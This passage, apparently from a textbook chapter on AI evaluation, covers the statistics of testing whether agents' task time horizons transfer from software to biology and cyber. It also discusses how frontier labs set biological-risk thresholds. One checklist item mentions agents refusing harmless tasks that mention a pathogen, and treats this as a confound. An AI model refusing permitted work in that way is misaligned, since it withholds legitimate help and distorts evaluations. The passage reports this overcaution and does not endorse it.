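A simpler method is to estimate each agent's horizon separately in the two domains and plot one against the other. Write $H$ for $\log_2$ of the 50% horizon in minutes. In the earlier model with two numbers for each domain, $H = (\theta - a)/b$. If an agent has the same $\theta$ in both, substituting gives

$$H_{\text{bio}} = \frac{a_{\text{soft}} - a_{\text{bio}}}{b_{\text{bio}}} + \frac{b_{\text{soft}}}{b_{\text{bio}}}\,H_{\text{soft}}$$

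The agents should therefore fall on a straight line. A slope of 1 means that horizons double equally fast in both domains. If the line also passes through the origin, the horizons are equal. Agents that lie further from the line than measurement error can explain are evidence of separate abilities.

In the earlier invented example, one agent had a horizon of 256 minutes in both software and biology, and a weaker one had 64 minutes in software and 16 in biology. On log scales, the line through them has a slope of 2 and predicts that an agent with a software horizon of 128 minutes will have a biology horizon of 64 minutes. If a third agent with that software horizon had a biology horizon of eight hours, it would be hard to believe that one shared ability explained the results. The test needs at least three agents because a line always fits two points.

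Three problems can distort the result. Software horizons are measured with error, which makes ordinary regression fit too flat a line, so the evaluator needs a method that allows for error on both axes. If the biology suite contains unusually hard tasks, all the points shift down together and still form a neat line. The evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the task families and refitting, as METR does for its confidence intervals. A plot covering several years will show a neat line even if the abilities are separate, because both improve over time, so the evaluator should check whether agents released around the same time rank in the same order in both domains.

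Each agent should use the same scaffold in both domains. If that is impossible, it helps to run several models in several scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, Bulut estimated models' abilities without results from the reference scaffold. These estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in that scaffold. Predictions for a new pairing of model and scaffold were off by about 4 percentage points when both had appeared in other pairings, and by 11 when only one had.

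### How many tasks the test needs

The main limit on all these methods is the number of tasks. Assume that the difficulty of task families of the same length has a standard deviation of 2 units of log-odds, and that the slope is 0.6 in both domains. Nobody has measured either number in biology. Averaging over more families reduces the noise, and dividing by the slope converts log-odds into doublings of human time. The standard error of the horizon ratio is then

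$$\frac{1}{0.6}\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{n_{\text{soft}}} + \frac{2^2}{n_{\text{bio}}}} \text{ doublings}$$

where each $n$ is a number of families. With 80 software families, about as many as METR has, and the three biology families of ABC-Bench, this comes to 1.96 doublings. The 95% interval extends 3.84 doublings either way, or a factor of about 14.

| Biology families | 95% interval on the horizon ratio, either way |
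|---|---|
| 3 | factor of 14 |
| 10 | factor of 4.6 |
| 30 | factor of 2.6 |
| 100 | factor of 2.0 |
| 300 | factor of 1.8 |
| Unlimited | factor of 1.7 |

One hundred biology tasks are enough for an interval of about a factor of two if each comes from a different family. Beyond that, the software suite limits how narrow the interval can get. Adding agents doesn't narrow the interval, because every agent faces the same unusually hard or easy tasks.

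METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from a collection of five tasks.

Random errors in human times matter less. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true time. With a slope of 0.6, such errors add about 0.9 units of noise. Combined with the assumed 2 units, this gives 2.2 units, an increase that about 20% more tasks would offset. Adding tasks doesn't average out errors that consistently run too high or too low in one domain.

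Comparing slopes requires more data than comparing horizons. With 100 families in each domain, spread evenly over the nine doublings from 4 minutes to 34 hours, the 95% interval for $\gamma$ would extend about 0.21 either way, a third of the slope. The spread of task lengths matters as much as the number of tasks. If GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems all take between 20 and 40 hours, the interval for biology's slope would extend about 1.2 either way, so the data would barely constrain the slope.

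### Why repeated runs add little

Running each agent more often adds little information because later runs mostly repeat the first result. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous.

Suppose an agent passes half of its runs overall. For 83% of tasks, repeated runs always give the same result, and for the other 17%, each run has a 50% chance of passing. If the evaluator runs 100 tasks once each, the variance of the average score is 0.25/100. Running each task eight times reduces it only to 0.213/100. The evaluator would get about the same precision by running 117 tasks once each, which takes 117 runs instead of 800.

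Zhao cites another sign that runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In METR's data, the horizon at which four runs in a row all succeed is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If human time alone determined the chance of success and the runs were independent, a slope of 0.6 would make it almost seven times shorter. A second run is still worth doing because it helps to measure the task noise, but an eighth rarely is.

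### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that the domains are the same and looks for evidence against that. If it finds none, the domains may be alike or the study may be too small to detect a difference. For instance, an evaluator with three biology task families could measure a biology horizon eight times as long as the software horizon, with a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.6 to 115. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes 1, but this doesn't show that the horizons match. If a nonsignificant result counted as confirming invariance, the weakest studies would be the most likely to confirm it. A very large study, on the other hand, would detect a 5% difference that is too small to matter.

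An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference, whereas an equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a set margin. The evaluator chooses this margin before seeing the data, as the largest difference that would be harmless in practice. Usually, the evaluator declares the domains equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin. If the whole interval lies outside the margin, the horizons differ by more than the margin. If the interval straddles an edge, the evaluator needs more tasks.

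The margin should come from the decision at stake. Software horizons double about every 3.6 months, so treating a biology horizon as equal when it is really twice as long amounts to being 3.6 months behind. The table gives the number of biology families needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true horizons are equal, under the same assumptions about noise and slope:

| Margin, either way | Equivalent progress in software | Biology families needed with 80 software families |
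|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 7.2 months | 34 |
| Factor of 3 | 5.7 months | 72 |
| Factor of 2 | 3.6 months | No number is enough |

For a factor of two, the evaluator would need about 190 families in each domain. A software suite of METR's size is too small to support that claim reliably, even with a perfect biology suite. If the true horizons differ a little, the evaluator would need even more families.

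A similar test for growth rates would need a much larger sample. An evaluator would need roughly 700 families in each domain to show that the slopes differ by less than 20%, which would keep a 3.6-month doubling time below about 4.3 months. A little over 110 would be enough for a margin of 50%. A study of realistic size could therefore show that horizons are roughly equal today without showing that they will grow at the same rate.

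### Choosing and checking anchor tasks

Anchor tasks are useful only if equal human time means equal difficulty on them. Dhar and colleagues picked the questions whose ranking was most stable. This method doesn't work across domains because no task appears in more than one, so people have to choose the anchors by their content, before anyone sees the agents' results.

Twin tasks can serve as anchors. An engineer writes a task that involves cleaning a table of server logs and fixing a script, then makes a second version in which the table contains gene measurements. The steps are the same and neither version needs specialist knowledge. Twins also give the same precision with fewer tasks. With 20 unrelated anchors in each domain, the assumed noise of 2 units leaves a 95% interval of about 1.2 units of log-odds either way, or two doublings. If twins differ in difficulty by only 0.5 units, 20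 pairs narrow the interval to about 0.2 units either way.

The evaluator then needs to check the anchors:

- Have programmers and biologists both attempt them under the same rules. If the biologists need three hours for a script that takes programmers one, the task doesn't have one human time and can't be an anchor.
- Look for refusals. An agent may decline a harmless job because it mentions a pathogen, and the gap would then say nothing about either ability or difficulty.
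- Drop each anchor in turn and refit. If one task changes the conclusion, report that.
- Repeat the analysis with a second set of anchors, since a different set can reverse which group looks weaker.

Testers should remove faulty tasks first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flag questions on which strong models do no better than weak ones. Experts who reviewed the flagged questions found flaws in up to 84% of them. After other researchers corrected flaws in a popular set of mathematics problems, one model rose from third-lowest to second place.

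The method assumes that one ability explains all the results, so Truong and colleagues warn that a sound question can look faulty if it depends on a different ability. Screening software and biology tasks together could therefore remove the biology tasks that show a separate ability. It is safer to screen each domain separately and remove a task only when an expert finds a fault in it.

### Item response theory with few agents

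Psychometricians developed these tools for thousands of people answering a few dozen questions, whereas AI evaluators have few agents and many tasks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting item response models, using 18,000 simulated combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question-level estimates when there were few AI models, or when the AI models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Real agents' abilities may not follow one, since several agents are often close together at the frontier, with a tail of older ones.

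Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues also warn that 30 test takers are too few to estimate question parameters well. METR has only 26 agents, so an evaluator should distrust DIF results for any single agent task. The regression for all domains is less affected by small samples because it uses human time to predict difficulty and estimates only a few numbers for each domain. But it still needs agents of varied ability and can give wrong results.

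*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that a task's estimated difficulty diverges when every agent passes it or every agent fails it. Dropping these tasks biases the comparison if one domain has more unsolved tasks than the other. A mixed model can keep them because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average for tasks of that length.

The best safeguard is to simulate results from the fitted model with $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set to zero, using the same numbers of agents and tasks as the actual data. The evaluator then runs the whole analysis on the simulated results and counts the false alarms. Bulut ran a similar simulation with leaderboards of 15 models and 6 scaffolds. The 95% intervals for untested pairings contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time, because six scaffolds are too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary. Three domains would raise the same problem if the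 evaluator treated them as a random sample of all domains, so the regression above treats $\delta$ and $\gamma$ as fixed numbers.

### A minimum design

No standard exists for such a study. The proposal below depends on the assumptions above about noise and slope, which a pilot should check before the full study begins.

The test needs about 100 task families in each of software, cyber and biology, with one task per family and task lengths spread evenly from a few minutes to about 34 hours. The biology tasks should all be done on a computer, since a horizon for physical lab work would depend on the robot or person doing it. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another chapter of the textbook on measuring AI, a task is most informative when an agent has an even chance of passing it, and the spread of lengths should provide such tasks for agents of different strengths. Nobody should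 add or remove tasks because of how agents did on them, since that would change $\delta$ directly. METR's existing cyber tasks have to move out of the software group.

In every domain, a task's length should be the geometric mean of the hands-on hours in at least three successful attempts. The people attempting it should be competent in the field but new to the task, and should work with their usual tools. With lengths spread as above, a task takes about 5.5 hours on average, so three successes on each of 100 tasks take around 1,600 hours. If half of all attempts fail and the failures take as long, the total is about 3,300 hours per domain, somewhat more than the 2,529 hours behind METR's original suite. At $200 an hour, that is roughly $650,000. If some task lengths have to be estimated, the share of estimated tasks should be the same in every domain and at every length.

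At least 20 agents should attempt every task in all three domains, using the same scaffold. A smaller sample makes it harder to test whether the domains share one ability. Even without measurement error, the upper 95% limit on the true spread of $u$ is 2.4 times the measured spread with 5 agents, but only about 1.4 times with 20. The agents should come from several developers, and some should date from the same few months. The newest model isn't essential, and it adds little if it passes nearly every task. A few models should also run in a second scaffold. Where developers allow it, evaluators should use versions that don't refuse tasks.

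Two runs per task are enough, for a total of 12,000. The token budget should grow with the task's human time, so that it doesn't cut off long tasks first. The evaluator should rerun a random sample of tasks, passes as well as failures, with double the budget. If success rates rise by more in one domain than in another, the budget is too small.

Before the first run, the evaluators should publish the anchors, the order of the tests, the rules for refusals and cheating, and the margins. Zhao has already preregistered four experiments on language models in this way. A factor of three is a realistic margin for the horizon ratio. With 100 families in each domain, equal horizons would pass at that margin about nine times in ten, but at a factor of two only about a third of the time. For the slopes, 50% is about the tightest margin this design can support. Afterwards, the evaluators should release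 the result of every run, because others need those results to try different anchors or find a broken file. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs data on individual questions.

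## What evaluators should do when invariance fails

An evaluator who runs these tests will usually find that only some levels of invariance hold. Each failure rules out only some inferences from software to biology or cybersecurity.

| What differs between the domains | What to report | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty at the same task length ($a$) | A horizon for each domain, and a conversion factor with its uncertainty | Any claim that the hours are equal |
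| Difficulty added by each doubling ($b$) | A horizon and a trend for each domain | A growth rate borrowed from software |
| Task noise | 50% and 80% horizons, both measured in the domain itself | An 80% horizon inferred from the 50% one |
| Whether human time predicts difficulty at all | Ability estimates, success rates or comparisons with experts | The horizon |
| The ability itself | A separate result for each domain | A pooled number |

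### When hours are still usable

A difference in $a$ alone is the least serious failure, because the ratio between the horizons is then the same for every agent. The evaluator can publish that ratio as a conversion factor and apply it to agents that nobody has tested on biology.

The factor works best with the software suite used to estimate it. If that suite contains unusually hard tasks, every software horizon will be too short and the factor will be too high by the same proportion, so the errors cancel. With 100 biology task families and the previous section's assumptions about noise, the 95% interval for a converted horizon is then about a factor of 1.6 either way, compared with a factor of 2 for the ratio itself. The 1.6 figure excludes random variation in the new agent's own results. The errors don't cancel if the factor comes from one suite and the horizon from another, so a new software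 suite needs a new factor.

Factors also go out of date. If developers start training heavily on biology, the old factor will understate biology horizons. Directly testing at least one agent from each new generation would show whether the factor still holds.

If $b$ differs, the ratio between the horizons changes as agents improve, and the evaluator has to measure a separate biology trend. Many older agents are still available, so the evaluator can estimate this trend without waiting for new ones by running agents from the past 18 months on the biology suite, with the same tasks and token budget for each. If only one agent has biology results, the evaluator can report its horizon but not a growth rate.

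If domains differ only in noise, 50% horizons still convert between them, but 80% horizons don't. Measuring an 80% horizon directly takes many tasks of about that length. An evaluator needs about 60 unrelated tasks to estimate a success rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points. With 20 tasks, the margin is about 18 points.

The threat determines which success rate matters. Someone attacking computer networks can try many targets, and an agent that succeeds on 10% of them has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one of 20, if its successes are independent. An 80% horizon would understate the threat from that agent. A laboratory project that depends on scarce material allows only a few failed attempts, so the 80% horizon may be more useful there.

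### When hours stop being useful

No conversion factor helps if human time barely predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the agents' estimated abilities instead. These have no unit like hours, but evaluators can still use them to rank the agents and, with the tasks' estimated difficulties, to predict success on each task.

Nguyen and Fithian also chart each agent's chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. Where the lines for different lengths are close together, how long a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether agents will fail it. On METR's suite, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. In a domain where success varies as little with task length as it does on Mertens and colleagues' office tasks, all the lines would nearly coincide, and a plain success rate would provide the same information.

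A poor fit can also mean that evaluators are using the wrong predictor. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that something other than human time may work better for robotics. For biology, evaluators could try the number of separate judgments a task requires, or the share of experts who solve it.

Evaluators can compare a model with experts without a time scale, as long as the conditions are fair. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on an RNA sequence modeling and design task that 57 people from the US machine-learning and biology job market had also attempted. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the company's chemical and biological (CB) findings, notes that organizers told people to spend at most two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. At the review's prices, each person's time was worth $300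 to $750 and the tokens cost $50. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget.

If the domains depend on different abilities, a pooled time horizon mostly reflects how the evaluator weights the domains. Suppose agent A has horizons of 8 hours in software and 1 hour in biology, while agent B has 2 hours and 4 hours. Both have a geometric mean of 2.8 hours. Counting software twice puts A ahead, with 4 hours to B's 2.5, while counting biology twice puts B ahead, with 3.2 hours to A's 2. An evaluator worried about biological weapons should look at the biology figures and ignore the average.

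### Partial and approximate invariance

Psychometricians rarely find that every question on a test works the same way in every group. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén argued in 1989 that analysts can still compare groups if some of the questions work the same way. Under *partial measurement invariance*, the analyst keeps the loadings and intercepts of those questions equal across groups and lets the others differ. The analyst then uses the invariant questions to compare the groups' average abilities. Each trait needs at least two invariant questions, one to set the scale and another to link the groups independently of the first.

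For time horizons, kinds of task can take the place of questions. A biology suite might consist of 60% data analysis tasks and 40% tasks that call for judgment about experiments. If the analysis tasks are as hard as software tasks of the same length, an agent's horizon on them equals its software horizon. If the judgment tasks are 1.8 units harder and $b$ is 0.6, its horizon on those is an eighth as long. Ignoring task noise, a single biology horizon would be a little under half the software horizon, which is too long for the judgment tasks and too short for the analysis tasks. Under partial invariance, the evaluator would use the software horizon for the analysis tasks only and measure the horizon on the judgment tasks separately.

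This approach needs evidence that the analysis tasks match software, such as results from the twin tasks in the previous section. The evaluator also has to choose the grouping in advance, or find it with half of the task families and confirm it with the other half. Otherwise, after enough attempts, some group of tasks will match software by chance.

Asparouhov and Muthén introduced *alignment* in 2014 for cases where nobody knows beforehand which questions are invariant, such as surveys of many countries. The analyst fits each group separately, then chooses the groups' averages and spreads to make the remaining differences between groups on each question as small as possible. The penalty for each difference is roughly its square root. The method therefore tends to leave a few large differences rather than many small ones, since four differences of 0.25 add up to a penalty of 2, while one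 difference of 1 has a penalty of only 1.

Alignment requires the same questions in every group, but the three domains have no tasks in common, so evaluators would need matched kinds of task in each domain, such as scripting, cleaning data and planning, with enough examples to measure the difficulty of each kind. Suppose five kinds of task are harder in biology by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2.8 units. Evaluators using alignment would attribute 1 unit to agents being weaker at biology and treat the extra 1.8 on the last kind as an exception. But biological material might instead make every task 1 unit harder, and alignment can't rule this out because it depends on the assumption that most kinds of task work alike across domains. As a rough limit, Muthén and Asparouhov suggest that no more than a quarter of the loadings and intercepts should differ.

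Bayesian methods allow another kind of approximate invariance, in which the analyst assumes from the start that any differences are small. For example, the analyst might expect the gap between biology and software to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, which allows horizons to differ by about a factor of two. With three biology families, and software difficulty already well measured, the data would get about 6% of the weight in the final estimate, so the domains would look nearly equal because the analyst had assumed they were. With 100 families, the data would get about 69%.

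### How current safety frameworks set thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its thresholds by type of danger, and none of them is a time horizon. It has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, and a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

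Both thresholds compare a model's help with what people could otherwise do. Hours would be a poor unit for CB-2, because a leading specialist may contribute an insight that others wouldn't reach in any amount of time.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to transfer between domains. It covers fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. Anthropic considers that field easier to assess and probably well suited to current systems. It also argues that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. Results in AI research therefore serve as an early warning for the other fields, but they don't measure how capable the model is in them.

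The versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in force at the end of 2025 also had separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, are expected to assess several risks separately, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. None of the three documents defined a biology threshold by a time horizon measured on software tasks.

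### Deciding with a conversion uncertain by a factor of 14

An evaluator with few biology results may still want to estimate an agent's biology horizon from its software horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent becomes dangerous when its biology horizon reaches 40 hours. Its software horizon is 10 hours, and the best guess is that its biology horizon is the same. But the evaluator has only three biology task families for estimating how the horizons convert, so the 95% interval for the biology horizon extends a factor of 14 either way, from about 43 minutes to 140 hours.

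If the uncertainty follows a bell curve in doublings, the chance that the agent has already reached 40 hours is about 15%. Whether this justifies safeguards depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm costs $F$, which includes lost sales and legitimate research that the safeguards block. False reassurance costs $R$, the expected harm from leaving a dangerous agent without safeguards. If $p$ is the chance that the agent is dangerous, adding safeguards costs $(1-p)F$ on average and leaving them off costs $pR$. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

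$$p > \frac{F}{F + R}$$

When false reassurance is three times as costly as a false alarm, the evaluator should act once the chance of danger exceeds 25%, so a 15% chance isn't enough. At ten times the cost, the cutoff is 9%, and the same agent needs safeguards. The table converts these cutoffs into the software horizon at which safeguards should begin:

| Cost of false reassurance relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance of danger exceeds | Software horizon, conversion uncertain by a factor of 14 | Software horizon, conversion uncertain by a factor of 2 |
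|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 3 times | 25% | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 10 times | 9% | 6.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 100 times | 1% | 1.7 hours | 18 hours |

When software horizons convert poorly to biology horizons, safeguards have to start earlier. At ten to one, they have to start at a horizon of 6.5 hours instead of 25, which is about seven months sooner at METR's current doubling time. The decision also depends on the evaluator's best guess of how the two horizons compare. If the evaluator thought biology horizons were a quarter as long as software horizons, the chance of danger would fall to about 2%, and the 10-hour agent wouldn't need safeguards at ten to one.

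A direct biology test could help answer the question, though it would make some errors. Suppose it detects 90% of dangerous agents and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If missing a dangerous agent costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the evaluator's best choice without the test is to add safeguards, at an average cost of $0.85F$, where $F$ is the cost of a false alarm. Following the test result lowers this to $0.32F$. If a false alarm costs $10 million, the test is worth up to $5.2 million. It is worth up to $2.5 million if a miss costs only three times as much as a false alarm. Either amount would cover the roughly $650,000 estimated in the previous section for timing biologists on 100 tasks, though running the agents would cost extra.

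At a hundred to one, the same test is worthless because the evaluator would add safeguards whatever the result. An agent that passes still has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1% cutoff. The test would have to detect about 96% of dangerous agents to affect the decision. A more severe danger therefore doesn't automatically justify paying for a test. If the available tests miss too many dangerous agents, the money is better spent on safeguards or on a better test.

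Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that biology benchmarks have a similar asymmetry. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of the real work. Evaluators can use cheap benchmarks to identify models that probably add little risk and save expensive tests for the rest. Ho and Berg think laboratory studies would be much more informative than benchmarks, and suggest that developers could run them every six months, for example, instead of for every model.

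### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

Anthropic has repeatedly added safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It restricted access to some biology research capabilities anyway. In July, it reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 for Claude Opus 5. These choices make sense if Anthropic considers false reassurance much worse than a false alarm.

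The evidence on Mythos 5.1, a later model, came from biology itself. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In a planning exercise, biologists with help from AI specialists had 16 hours with the model to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

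Those results suggest that the model can replace some expertise, but Anthropic concluded that it fell short of CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, had poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts were likely to catch. Biology experts rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, and no biology or chemistry expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic still applied the same extra restrictions as for Mythos 5.

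*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the conclusion but objects that it depends on the judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. If 30% of experts would give the top mark to a model that had crossed the threshold, a panel of three would miss it 34% of the time and a panel of ten about 3% of the time. The review also calls for outside checks because Anthropic reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

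Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows why hours alone could mislead here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the work teams produced in a similar 16-hour exercise would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. This figure is an estimate of how long a team would need without the model, while a horizon depends on how often an agent succeeds on its own, so the result does not establish a biology horizon of three weeks. Also, no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

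Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide that it had. Without an answer, a series of modest gains might never trigger a decision, and Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon the model has reduced. This would give developers a stated reason to add safeguards while it was still unclear whether the model had crossed a main threshold.

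Developers also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the novel-weapons and AI research thresholds since the previous report. If a developer revises a threshold, evaluators should also check earlier models against the new wording. Otherwise, a change in the definition could be mistaken for a change in what models can do.

### Lewis's objection and the case for a rough index

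Some critics doubt that any common scale can measure how fast AI is improving. In an August 2026 essay that Nguyen and Fithian list among the critiques of time horizons, Gregory Lewis argues that capability scores can be used to rank models but not to say precisely how much better one is than another. He sees no unit of AI capability comparable to a degree of temperature, although people can sometimes tell that one gap in capability is much larger than another.

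The spacing between models in the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on an assumed curve relating capability to benchmark scores. Other curves can fit about as well but give different spacing. Lewis found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so replacing the index scores with ranks barely changes the chart.

Time horizons have a unit, but Lewis argues that treating hours as amounts of capability gives absurd results. In the essay's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady gains in AI ability would appear as exponential growth in time horizons.

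The mix of tasks might also explain why progress seemed to speed up in 2024. METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of the longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply. Agents improving at a steady rate would then appear to accelerate as they moved from the shortest tasks to the longer ones. Lewis presents this as a possible explanation that fits the data, but a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

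The objection affects Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model can cross it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose a capability index stands at 100, 110, 120 and 140 in successive years, so that progress looks twice as fast in the last year. Another scale could keep the same order but put the last model at 130, and the acceleration would disappear. Anthropic defines the doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year, which avoids comparing points directly. But any estimate of where ordinary progress would have led still depends on the scale.

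Others think an imperfect measure can still give a useful warning. Nguyen and Fithian cite Jacob Steinhardt, who compares the time-horizon chart to the Keeling Curve and suggests that it could guide the response to AI risk. They themselves think estimated abilities may be valuable even when the conversion to hours fails.

A ranking of models is enough for some warnings. An evaluator can decide to run a biology test on every model that ranks above the last one tested, without knowing how far above it is. This rule only requires the ranking to carry over to biology, but nobody has properly checked whether it does.

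Defenders of a common scale can also point out that differences in log-odds have a practical meaning. If the model with one shared slope fits, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 2.7. Lewis accepts that such a model can give real intervals, but says those intervals measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may be only loosely related to the capability people care about.

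For a safety threshold, evaluators can test that relationship. Suppose models at 150, 160 and 170 on some index pass 5%, 20% and 55% of a direct biology test. If the order holds, a model at 165 should pass between 20% and 55%, even if the index is rescaled in a way that preserves the order. But a model at 180 lies beyond the data, and any forecast for it depends on assumptions about the scale. The newest and most capable models usually lie beyond the data too, so a high score on a common index is a good reason to run the biology test on them rather than rely on the index score. Lewis similarly recommends replacing broad claims about capability with specific evidence, such as security incidents, insurance premiums and reported vulnerabilities for cyber risk.
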